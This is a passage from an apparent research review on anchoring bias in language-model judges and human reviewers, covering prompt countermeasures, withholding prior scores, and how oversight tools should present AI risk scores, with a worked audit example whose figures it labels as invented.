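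Copying the number would be no more sensible than being biased by it, because in both cases an uncertain model gives weight to a number that carries no information. This is evidence against the view that models use numbers only as far as they are informative. The best defense of that view is that the prompt didn't label the number irrelevant, and a model might treat any sentence before a question as relevant. Disabling the attention heads responsible for copying could stop a model judge from repeating a prior score of 2.0, but it might do little if the score changes how the judge processes the draft.

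All the models in the slot-machine and activation studies were small by current standards, and the largest one in the negotiation study had 32 billion parameters. Larger models may work differently. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) tested 26 models and found that larger ones were less prone to repeat sentences from the prompt. Numbers that Jhang described as random also barely affected the answers of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, although both models could already answer many of the questions. Outside researchers can't trace pathways inside those two models because the developers have not released their weights. They could trace them in gpt-oss-120b, ideally using questions about invented quantities, on which its answers followed the anchor almost completely.

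## Which countermeasures reduce the effect

Leaving a number out of the prompt is the only countermeasure that reliably stops it from affecting a model's judgment. Researchers have also tried leaving the number in and adding a warning, asking for more reasoning, supplying other hints or changing the form of the answer. Some of these measures helped on particular tasks, but none worked everywhere, and several made the effect stronger.

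Lou and Sun tried four kinds of prompt on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, telling the models to ignore the anchoring hint, reason step by step, start from general principles, or reflect on an answer and revise it. None was enough to remove the effect. However, their hints could reasonably inform a prediction, so random prior scores make a cleaner test.

### Warnings and reasoning on a scoring task

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two added instructions on GPT-4.1 as a judge of the summary about relativity. One was a warning to rate the answer on the rubric alone and disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The other was a reasoning instruction to assess each criterion separately, with evidence from the answer, before giving a score. GPT-4.1 rated the summary 100 times without the score block and 100 times with each of four prior scores (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9).

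| Added instruction | Rating without the block | Rating with the block | Total score effect | Change in rating per point of prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.43 | 0.267 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.46 | −0.007 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.63 | 0.506 |

The last column works like an anchoring index, and it shows that the value of the prior score had almost no effect after the warning. If the ratings follow a straight line, the warned judge gives about 4.05 after a prior score of 1.0 and 4.03 after a prior score of 3.9. But the same judge gives 4.50 when the block is absent, so including the block lowers the summary's rating by almost half a point, whatever number is in it. Comparing only the two prompts with prior scores would miss this drop.

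Reasoning made the judge depend more on the prior score. On the same assumption, its rating rises from about 3.1 after a prior score of 1.0 to 4.5 after one of 3.9, compared with a rise from 3.4 to 4.2 without any added instruction. The judge may have used the prior score as further evidence in its reasoning, but the experiment did not test this.

Both instructions also raised the rating the summary received without the block. The total effect was larger under reasoning because of this increase, since the rating with the block hardly changed. The warning lifted the rating with the block above the acceptance mark of 4.0, but it also made the judge more lenient toward work with no prior score, so a team using the warning would need to reconsider its acceptance mark.

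### The same instructions on compliance labels

The warning did better on the compliance messages. Without it, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label lowered its accuracy by 7.8 percentage points on the 219 messages that Llama-3-8B had labeled correctly. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. The 95% interval around this estimated loss of zero runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6, but the improvement over the unwarned prompt was statistically reliable.

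The label can still have influence when the net loss is zero. The warned judge changed seven messages from the correct label to the wrong one it was shown, and changed at least as many others from wrong to right. The warning also gave less protection on the 222 messages that Llama-3-8B had mislabeled, where the wrong label cut the share that GPT-4.1 corrected from 29.7% to 22.5%.

Adding the two groups together gives the number of correct labels out of all 441 messages:

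| Added instruction | Correct without an earlier label | Correct after a wrong label | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 215 | 175 | 40 |
| Warning | 229 | 213 | 16 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 231 | 187 | 44 |

The warning prevented more than half of the harm. Reasoning helped GPT-4.1 label slightly more messages correctly, but it did not reduce the effect of the wrong suggestion on its labels.

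These results may conflict less with those from the scoring task than they seem to. In both cases, the warning made the judge follow the earlier result less closely. On the compliance messages, following the label probably caused most of the harm. On the summary, something else about the block also lowered the rating, and the warning did not remove that effect. One summary and one compliance system are too little evidence to confirm this explanation.

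Instructions to ignore something can also push a judgment too far the other way. Jhang gave models a short description of a situation and asked how likely an outcome was. In separate calls, Jhang revealed the outcome and told the models to set it aside and predict from the situation alone. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the outcome a lower probability in these calls than when they didn't know it. Removing the instruction raised Claude's estimates by 3.9 percentage points. Jhang does not attribute the low estimates to any one cause, but overcorrection would explain them.

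### More reasoning, more knowledge or a second try

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* tested a wider range of measures on two small models. Some changed the prompt, for example by asking for careful thought, adding a helpful background fact or giving the model another turn to refine its answer. In the two-phase version, the model first set a standard for its thinking and then used it to answer. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on conversations that showed no anchoring, and tried DoLa, a method that chooses words by contrasting an earlier layer's predictions with the last layer's. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model was anchored.

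| Countermeasure | Llama-3.1-8B, two-step test | Llama-3.1-8B, unrelated number | Qwen2.5-7B, two-step test | Qwen2.5-7B, unrelated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Request for careful thought | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Background fact | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Second turn to refine | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.3% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 27.5% |
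| DoLa, high layers | 38.3% | 38.9% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Two-phase reasoning | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

Most of the differences are small. The two-step test has 60 questions and the other has 40, so one or two questions can change a result by a few percentage points. Two-phase reasoning succeeded most clearly in the two-step test, where it halved the share of anchored questions for Llama. But it raised Qwen's share from 35% to 50% when the number was unrelated.

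Llama's share more than doubled with the background facts, even though more knowledge should make a model rely less on a stray number. This may be because the facts contain numbers of their own, or because they make the answers more variable, which raises this test's measure of change even if no answers move toward the anchor.

Models trained to reason seem less prone to anchoring than models only told to reason. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B had the lowest overall shares of anchored questions in the study, but they differ from the other models in much more than reasoning. In the same study, the anchor appeared less often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on questions where the model was not anchored. Reasoning about other considerations may have reduced anchoring, or those questions may simply have offered more to consider.

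In the price negotiations run by Takenami and colleagues, the seller's anchoring tactic affected the reasoning model QwQ less than its base model, but o1 did better than GPT-4o only when it was warned. Suppressing attention heads left most of the anchoring effect in place.

### Hints on both sides of the answer

Lou and Sun gave the models a low and a high hint together to test whether their opposing effects would cancel. Showing both hints reduced anchoring only on the 8 of 12 questions where the model's answer without hints fell between the two.

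A weighted average explains why. Suppose a model gives each hint a weight of 0.2 and its own estimate a weight of 0.6, and the hints are temperatures of 60°F and 76°F. If its own estimate is 68°F, the result is:

0.6 × 68 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 76 = 68

The hints cancel exactly. If its own estimate is 58°F, the result is 62°F, because both hints pull upward.

Lou and Sun recommend collecting hints from many angles, which makes sense for a forecast with several real sources. It is less useful for a model judge with one prior score. To choose a second score that cancels the first, the software would need to know how the judge rates the work without seeing either score, and it could then just use that rating. An invented second score would also give the judge false information. Several real reviews would be better, if the reviewers don't share the same errors.

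### Several estimates instead of one

When a person makes several estimates of the same quantity, their average is sometimes more accurate than a single guess. Jhang adapted this idea by asking models for five estimates in one answer, each with a weight for how likely it was, and taking the weighted average. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, estimated the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club:

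0.15 × 0.5% + 0.30 × 1% + 0.30 × 2% + 0.15 × 3% + 0.10 × 5% = 1.925%

Asked for a single estimate, it answered 2%.

The format's effect on anchoring depended on the model. With numbers described as random, the average anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. Neither change is firm evidence of an effect, because the indices for single answers were very uncertain in both models and Jhang did not formally test either change. The only formal test of whether the format changes the response to random numbers used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found no statistically significant difference.

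Asking for more estimates can also reduce accuracy. Jhang gave four models, including Qwen3-8B, problems that required combining a base rate with a test result. The average error was 5.1 percentage points for a single direct answer, 7.8 for several unweighted estimates and 10.5 for several weighted ones. Asking the models to work through the arithmetic reduced the error to 0.8. Step-by-step reasoning therefore helps when a problem requires a calculation, even though it did not stop a prior score from influencing GPT-4.1's ratings.

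Jhang also tried to make copying harder by changing the answer scale. On similar problems, 31% of responses repeated a percentage from the problem when the scale ran from 0 to 100, compared with 1% when it ran from 0 to 13. However, the average error was about 7 percentage points higher on the 0 to 13 scale.

### Ignoring information and not having it

A judge cannot be anchored by a score it never receives. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether telling a model to ignore information works as well as withholding it. They studied gender and race instead of numbers, but the comparison applies to any information a judge should not use.

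The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Each decision came in eight versions with different combinations of gender and race, and in a blinded version that mentioned neither. For every answer, they calculated the log odds, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". The table shows the average distance in log odds from the blinded answer. A distance of 1.34 would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 79% or 21%.

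| Prompt with gender and race included | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore gender and race | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Consider only a redacted copy shown later in the prompt | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Decide as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Most of the instructions reduced the average differences between groups, but every instruction moved the answers further from what the model would have decided without the information. GPT-4.1's flat response to the prior score follows the same pattern. Comparing one group with another, or a low score with a high one, cannot reveal a shift that affects them all.

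Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore gender and race, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. The models sometimes failed to remove this information fully, and a third of GPT-4.1's prompts in these calls still contained gendered pronouns. The researchers therefore supplied the copy's answer to a correctly redacted prompt. Both models usually adopted that answer, and their final answers were closer to the blinded ones than with any other method.

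But they did not always adopt it. In a separate test with 60 disputes between the user and another person, GPT-4.1 accepted the blinded copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't. Software that needs a blind judgment should therefore use the copy's answer directly instead of passing it back to a model that has seen what was hidden from the copy.

For a model judge, the software can usually leave the score out, so no model has to redact it. The software may need to remove more than the number, though. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, stating that a text contained errors, without saying how many, raised the average count by about 0.6 for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The word "revision" or an attempt number could influence a grader similarly.

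### What withholding costs

Leaving out a competent grader's score also removes evidence. The cost depends on how well the judge would have used it. For the earlier judge with a typical error of 0.5 and a prior score with a typical error of 1.0, the best weight on the score was 0.2. With any weight w, the variance of the combined rating is:

w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 0.25

This equals the judge's own variance of 0.25 when w is 0.4. If the errors are independent and neither estimate tends to be too high or too low, the break-even weight is twice the best weight. Showing the score therefore improves accuracy if the judge gives it less than twice the best weight, and reduces accuracy if the judge gives it more.

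GPT-4.1 gave the prior score a weight of about 0.27 on the relativity summary. By this rule, a real score would help only if the earlier grader's typical error were less than about 2.5 times GPT-4.1's own. With step-by-step reasoning, the weight rose to 0.51 and the limit fell to about 1.7 times. The warning worked worst, because the score's value barely affected the judge's rating but the presence of the block still lowered it. Withholding the block would have avoided the drop without losing useful information.

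*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* recommends leaving out expected error counts by default. Omitting them seems to do little harm, since even the true count barely improved the models' corrections. Withholding a detailed review that points to a specific bug could do more harm, because such a review could be much more useful than a count.

Showing the judge a score after it has given a blind rating may still compromise its independence. In pricing experiments by Cohen and Hage-Youssef, Claude abandoned its own price far more often when the suggestion came afterward as a challenge. A safer method is for the software to withhold the score from the judge and average it with the blind rating, with weights based on their past accuracy.

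### Which results extend beyond one task

The broadest finding is that prompts do not remove the anchoring effect. It covers several GPT, Llama and Qwen models, and tasks including forecasts, factual estimates and ratings. Most of those models are now old, and the newer ones that Jhang tested barely responded to random numbers, so a countermeasure had little effect to reduce.

The more encouraging results are narrower in scope. The evidence that the warning works with labels comes from GPT-4.1 and one company's compliance system. Two-phase reasoning reduced anchoring in the two-step test for two small models, but not when the number was unrelated. Only one summary reports that a warning can make answers vary less with the score without reducing the total effect, although Christian and Mazor found a similar pattern in two models with a different kind of information. Withholding the score does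 not depend on how a model responds to instructions, but whether it improves accuracy depends on how good the score was.

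## How oversight tools should present scores

An oversight tool is software that passes an AI system's work to a reviewer, who may be a person or another model. Many tools display a score beside the work, and their designers have to decide whether, when and in what form to show it. Most experiments on these questions involve people, mainly doctors, judges and social workers who saw an AI system's output while making their own decisions.

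### People who review beside an AI

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. They were more accurate overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one.

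The experiment used no random numbers, so it cannot separate anchoring from sensible use of advice. Rosbach and colleagues also cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way toward advice, and a study in which general practitioners moved 54% of the way toward an AI's estimate of cancer risk.

The harm is easier to see when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps reflect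 both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without the AI. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition.

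*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured the benefit as well as the harm, by comparing people's readings of X-rays before and after they saw the AI's output. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those figures held for any mix of cases, the feedback would break even when:

share right × 13.4 = (1 − share right) × 4.8

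This gives 4.8 ÷ 18.2, or about 26%. For students, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, the break-even share is about 42%. A reasonably accurate AI therefore improves average accuracy even though people sometimes adopt its mistakes.

But an average can hide a change in the kind of error. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI support, false alarms fell from 126 to 57, but missed cancers rose from 61 to 84. The AI was calibrated on ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer, so a low score may have reassured the radiologists more than it should have.

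### Judging before the AI's output appears

Oversight tools can protect a reviewer's independence by asking for a judgment before showing the AI's output. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The last two rows of the table cover only findings on which experts usually agree.

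| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first made radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In the last two rows, judging first loses 2 points when the AI is right and gains 4 when it is wrong, so it helps overall only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings. The differences are small and come from few people, so the one-third figure is only a rough guide.

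The radiologists who judged first then made little use of the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI's flags. Recording a diagnosis seems to have made them reluctant to revise it. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step did not slow them down.

Claude had the opposite problem in the pricing experiments by Cohen and Hage-Youssef, where it usually abandoned its own price after one challenge. Asking reviewers for a judgment before showing them the score produces an independent record in both cases, but once they see the score, they may give it far too little or far too much weight.

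Giving people more time might also help. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tested this by varying how long people had to decide, on the theory that moving away from an AI's answer takes time. In the pathology experiment, where half the images had a time limit, people gave the AI's number more weight under the limit. Wrong advice didn't overturn correct estimates more often, but when it did, the errors were larger. This does not conflict with the earlier finding that time has no effect on ordinary anchoring, because relying on a good tool can be sensible when time is short.

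### Risk scores in courts and child protection

Risk scores have influenced judges much less than the random demands in the sentencing experiments did. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a randomized trial of 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A scoring system rated the risk that an arrested person would miss a court date or commit a new crime, then recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge saw the scores and recommendation in a random half of the cases.

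The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the hearings where the judge saw it and 69.9% of those where the judge did not. The 5.6-percentage-point difference is reliable, but seeing the recommendation did not make the decisions more accurate. The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, mostly by imposing bail on people who would not have committed a crime if released, so more deference to the system would probably not have helped.

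Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this and other research on risk scores in criminal justice. They found at most modest effects on decisions, frequent overrides and little sign that judges rely on the scores too much. In one study, the scores' influence fell over time. The scores predict only moderately well, so it is reasonable to treat them with caution.

The strongest case for showing a score comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in which teams of about six social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random subset of the 4,681 cases, the teams could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Children in those cases had 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries than children in the other cases, although the teams investigated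 no more families overall.

The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They did not investigate more of the children with high scores, and they correctly identified some of those children as safe. Notes from their meetings suggest that they paid more attention to the new allegation because the score summarized the family's history. The workers also knew what information went into the score and had helped design the tool.

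*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found a benefit in a second trial, with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score directed more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

These results suggest that a score is most useful when it condenses information the reviewer has no time to read. For example, a risk score could summarize thousands of lines of an agent's activity log for the person overseeing it. A previous grader's rating of three paragraphs is less useful to a reviewer who is about to read those paragraphs.

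### What happens when a tool hides only some scores

A designer might try to show scores only when they are likely to be right. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with severe breathing problems. An AI scored each of three possible causes from 0 to 100. For conditions on which the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with its scores.

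Another group of clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the misleading scores. Their accuracy partly recovered, but they left more patients without needed treatment than clinicians working without AI, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that the message did not mean the patient was free of the condition.

A gap where a score usually appears can therefore influence reviewers too. This is a reason to remove the field for every case instead of blanking it for some, although the experiment did not compare the two. Hiding a risk score is also not always the cautious choice, because reviewers may take its absence as reassurance and approve something dangerous.

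### Keeping the reviewer's judgment independent

The table lists the main design choices. "Tested" means researchers compared judgments with and without the feature, and "inferred" means the recommendation follows from related findings.

| Design choice | Model reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave old scores out of retries | Tested with random scores and wrong labels | Inferred |
| Record a judgment before revealing the score | Tested on prices | Tested in radiology |
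| Combine the judgment and the score by formula | Inferred | Inferred |
| State the score's source, meaning and track record | Source and accuracy tested, with mixed results | Inferred |
| Avoid needless decimals | Inferred | Tested on prices, not AI scores |
| Leave out the expected number of faults | Tested | Inferred |

When a grader receives a revised draft, the software should keep the old score in its log but out of the grader's prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues also recommend excluding irrelevant metadata where the workflow allows it. They did not test this with real scores, so the benefit of removing those is an inference. The advice applies only to the grader, because the model writing the revision may still need the earlier review to know what to fix.

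Old judgments can also persist within a conversation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a model that assessed many review comments on the same scientific paper in one session. For one paper, it rated three similar concerns as significant, with nearly identical reasoning, while experts rated them only marginally significant. The study suggests judging each item separately or resetting the model between items. It did not compare these options, and a model that is too strict might make the same mistake in separate sessions.

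The grading method also matters. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), AI judges set the difficulty of actions in a wargame after players had stated their odds of success. A correlation of −1 between the odds and the difficulty would mean that the judge adopted the player's number. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation was −0.93 under a partly rule-based method and −0.31 under one that gave the judge more discretion. Switching models under the same method made less difference. However, each judge wrote both numbers in the same response, so the correlation partly reflects how it composed its answer. A team that changes its grading instructions should still retest for anchoring, even if it keeps the same model.

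Once the tool has an independent judgment, it must be combined with the score, which people do poorly. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored how much they overlapped with what the radiologists already knew. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that ignoring this overlap can make a person's decisions worse even when the AI's signal is informative.

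Software can avoid both errors by applying the weighting formula outside the model, with an allowance for shared mistakes. But a fixed formula has no way to detect a score that makes no sense in a particular case, which the child-protection teams were able to do. If the blind rating is 4.6 and the other score is 1.5 with a weight of 0.2, the result is 3.98. That suggests a borderline draft, but one of the graders has probably missed something important. The tool should send such large disagreements to another reviewer.

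### Explaining what a number means

A reviewer who sees a risk score of 6 needs to know what happened in earlier cases that scored 6. Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, make this point about AI scores in radiology. One product for reading mammograms uses a scale from 1 to 10 and another uses percentages, and a software update can change what either number means. Two radiologists may also respond differently to the same score because neither knows how often cases with that score turn out to be cancer.

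One proposal is to show two error rates with each score. The false discovery rate is the share of cases with that score or higher that are healthy. The false omission rate is the share of cases below that score that have the disease. In a cancer example, a score of 0.2 has a false discovery rate of 98% and a false omission rate of 0.24%. About 20 out of 1,000 patients at or above 0.2 have cancer, compared with two or three out of 1,000 below it. So although 0.2 looks low, patients at or above it have about eight times the risk of those below it.

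An oversight tool could likewise state what share of past actions with a given risk score proved harmful. Bernstein and colleagues recommend calculating the rates from local cases, since a rate from one population may be wrong for another. They present their whole proposal as a hypothesis and describe how to test it.

Models acting as reviewers respond to a source's reputation but sometimes ignore its stated reliability. Showing the source's track record therefore gives a model the information it needs to weigh the score, but the model may not use it.

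The number of decimals in a score also affects how people interpret it. Janiszewski and Uy (2008) found that people adjust less from a precise price such as $4,988 than from a round one such as $5,000. In 12,581 home sales in Florida, houses with precise list prices also sold closer to those prices. But experts can react the other way, as Loschelder and colleagues (2016) found when extreme precision made them doubt the competence of the person making an offer.

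Suppose a grader rates the same draft ten times and its ratings vary from 3.4 to 4.1. Displaying a single rating of 3.82 would be false precision, because the last digit would probably change on the next run. The range "3.4 to 4.1" describes the evidence better and shows that the draft might fall on either side of an acceptance mark of 4.0. A range may also anchor reviewers less than a decimal does, but this is an inference from research on prices and may not hold for models.

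Categories such as "low risk" and "high risk" avoid false precision but create a sharp boundary. In the veterinary experiment, a red triangle appeared next to findings when the AI's confidence was above 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked 20% of findings as present when its confidence was just below that threshold and 48% when it was just above. Radiologists who made their own judgments first marked 25% and 40%, so part of the jump reflects the findings themselves. After a fuller adjustment, Fogliato and colleagues estimated the jump at 24 points for radiologists who saw the output from the start and 11 points for those who judged first, which leaves about 13 points for the early display of the triangle.

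Categories are therefore best used when crossing a boundary changes what the reviewer should do, such as when every action above a certain risk needs two approvals. In other cases, showing a range with its track record avoids exaggerating small differences.

The tool should not state how many faults it expects the reviewer to find. When models were given a count, it changed how many errors they reported much more than it improved their corrections. A form with five numbered boxes might have a similar effect on people, though this is an inference. If a system must include a count, *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* recommends tracking how often the reviewer's total matches it exactly.

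### An audit with 200 cases

Results from other models and prompts can suggest a design, but a team needs to test its own tool. Suppose a model judge rates drafts from 0 to 5 and accepts those that score at least 4.0. The team has the judge rate 200 drafts under four versions of the prompt, with a separate call for each rating. The first version has no score block. The second is a matched control, which has the full block with "Prior score: not recorded". In the third, the software inserts a random low score between 1.0 and 3.0, and in the fourth, a random high score between 4.0 and 5.0. The team runs the matched control twice to see how much the judge's ratings vary by chance.

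These are invented results:

| Version | Average rating | Drafts accepted | Decisions that differ from the matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score block | 3.90 | 104 | 14 (7%) |
| Matched control | 3.80 | 98 | – |
| Matched control, second run | 3.80 | 98 | 8 (4%) |
| Random low score (average 2.0) | 3.44 | 76 | 28 (14%) |
| Random high score (average 4.5) | 3.94 | 106 | 18 (9%) |

The total score effects are:

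low scores: 3.44 − 3.90 = −0.46

high scores: 3.94 − 3.90 = +0.04

High scores have little net effect because two effects nearly cancel. In the matched control, the block lowers the average by 0.10 even without a number, and adding a high number then raises it by 0.14. The average effect across high and low scores is −0.21, but a retry loop that returns only rejected drafts would mostly produce low scores, so the low-score effect of −0.46 is a better estimate for that loop.

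The anchoring index is:

(3.94 − 3.44) ÷ (4.5 − 2.0) = 0.20

If the difference between a draft's two ratings has a standard deviation of 0.6, the average difference has a standard error of 0.6 ÷ √200, or about 0.04. The 95% interval for the index then runs from about 0.17 to 0.23. Adding more drafts would narrow the interval more reliably than re-rating the same ones.

The judge changed its decision on 28 drafts when it saw a low score. Eight decisions changed even when the prompt stayed the same, so about 20 of the 28 changes, or 10% of all drafts, exceed normal variation. If 25 of the 28 went from acceptance to rejection, the low scores are causing the judge to reject good drafts.

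What the team should do depends on how the measures combine:

| Result | What it probably means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Index and total effect both near 0 | The judge ignores the score | Remove it, since it adds nothing |
| Index near 0, but a clear total effect | The block shifts ratings whatever number it contains | Remove or reword the block |
| Index above 0, but less than twice the best weight | The score could improve accuracy | Test it with real scores |
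| Index more than twice the best weight | The judge relies on the score too much | Withhold the score and combine by formula |
| Small index, but many flipped decisions | Many drafts are close to the acceptance mark | Send borderline drafts to a second blind reviewer |

The random scores look real to the judge, so the index of 0.20 estimates the weight the judge would give real scores. That weight would be ideal if the earlier grader rated the same draft, made errors independent of the judge's, and had a typical error twice as large. If the score belongs to an earlier draft, as in the example where the best weight was 0.11, then 0.20 is close to the break-even point, and showing the score would gain almost nothing even if the judge allowed for the revision.

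A test with random scores can measure how strongly the judge responds to scores, but not whether real scores would help. To find that out, the team needs to compare the judge's errors with and without real scores on drafts for which it already knows the right decision. If the judge makes fewer errors with real scores, a nonzero anchoring index is not a reason to hide them.

Human reviewers may remember a case, so when the audit tests people, each person should see a case only once, with the version assigned at random. The team should use closed cases so that a false score can't affect a live decision. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) includes a small comparison in which two people reviewed 60 AI-made video ads with the AI judges' findings hidden. They took a median of 2.9 minutes per ad, compared with 4.1 minutes in the main round, where reviewers saw the findings. But the groups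 were mostly different people, and one of the two reviewers had also reviewed ads in the main round, so hiding the findings may not explain the difference.

The team should record what reviewers decide to do as well as how they rate each case, because an audit of ratings alone can miss a score's effect on decisions. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors rated breast images and recommended what to do next after seeing wrong AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly, they changed their recommendation to follow the AI.
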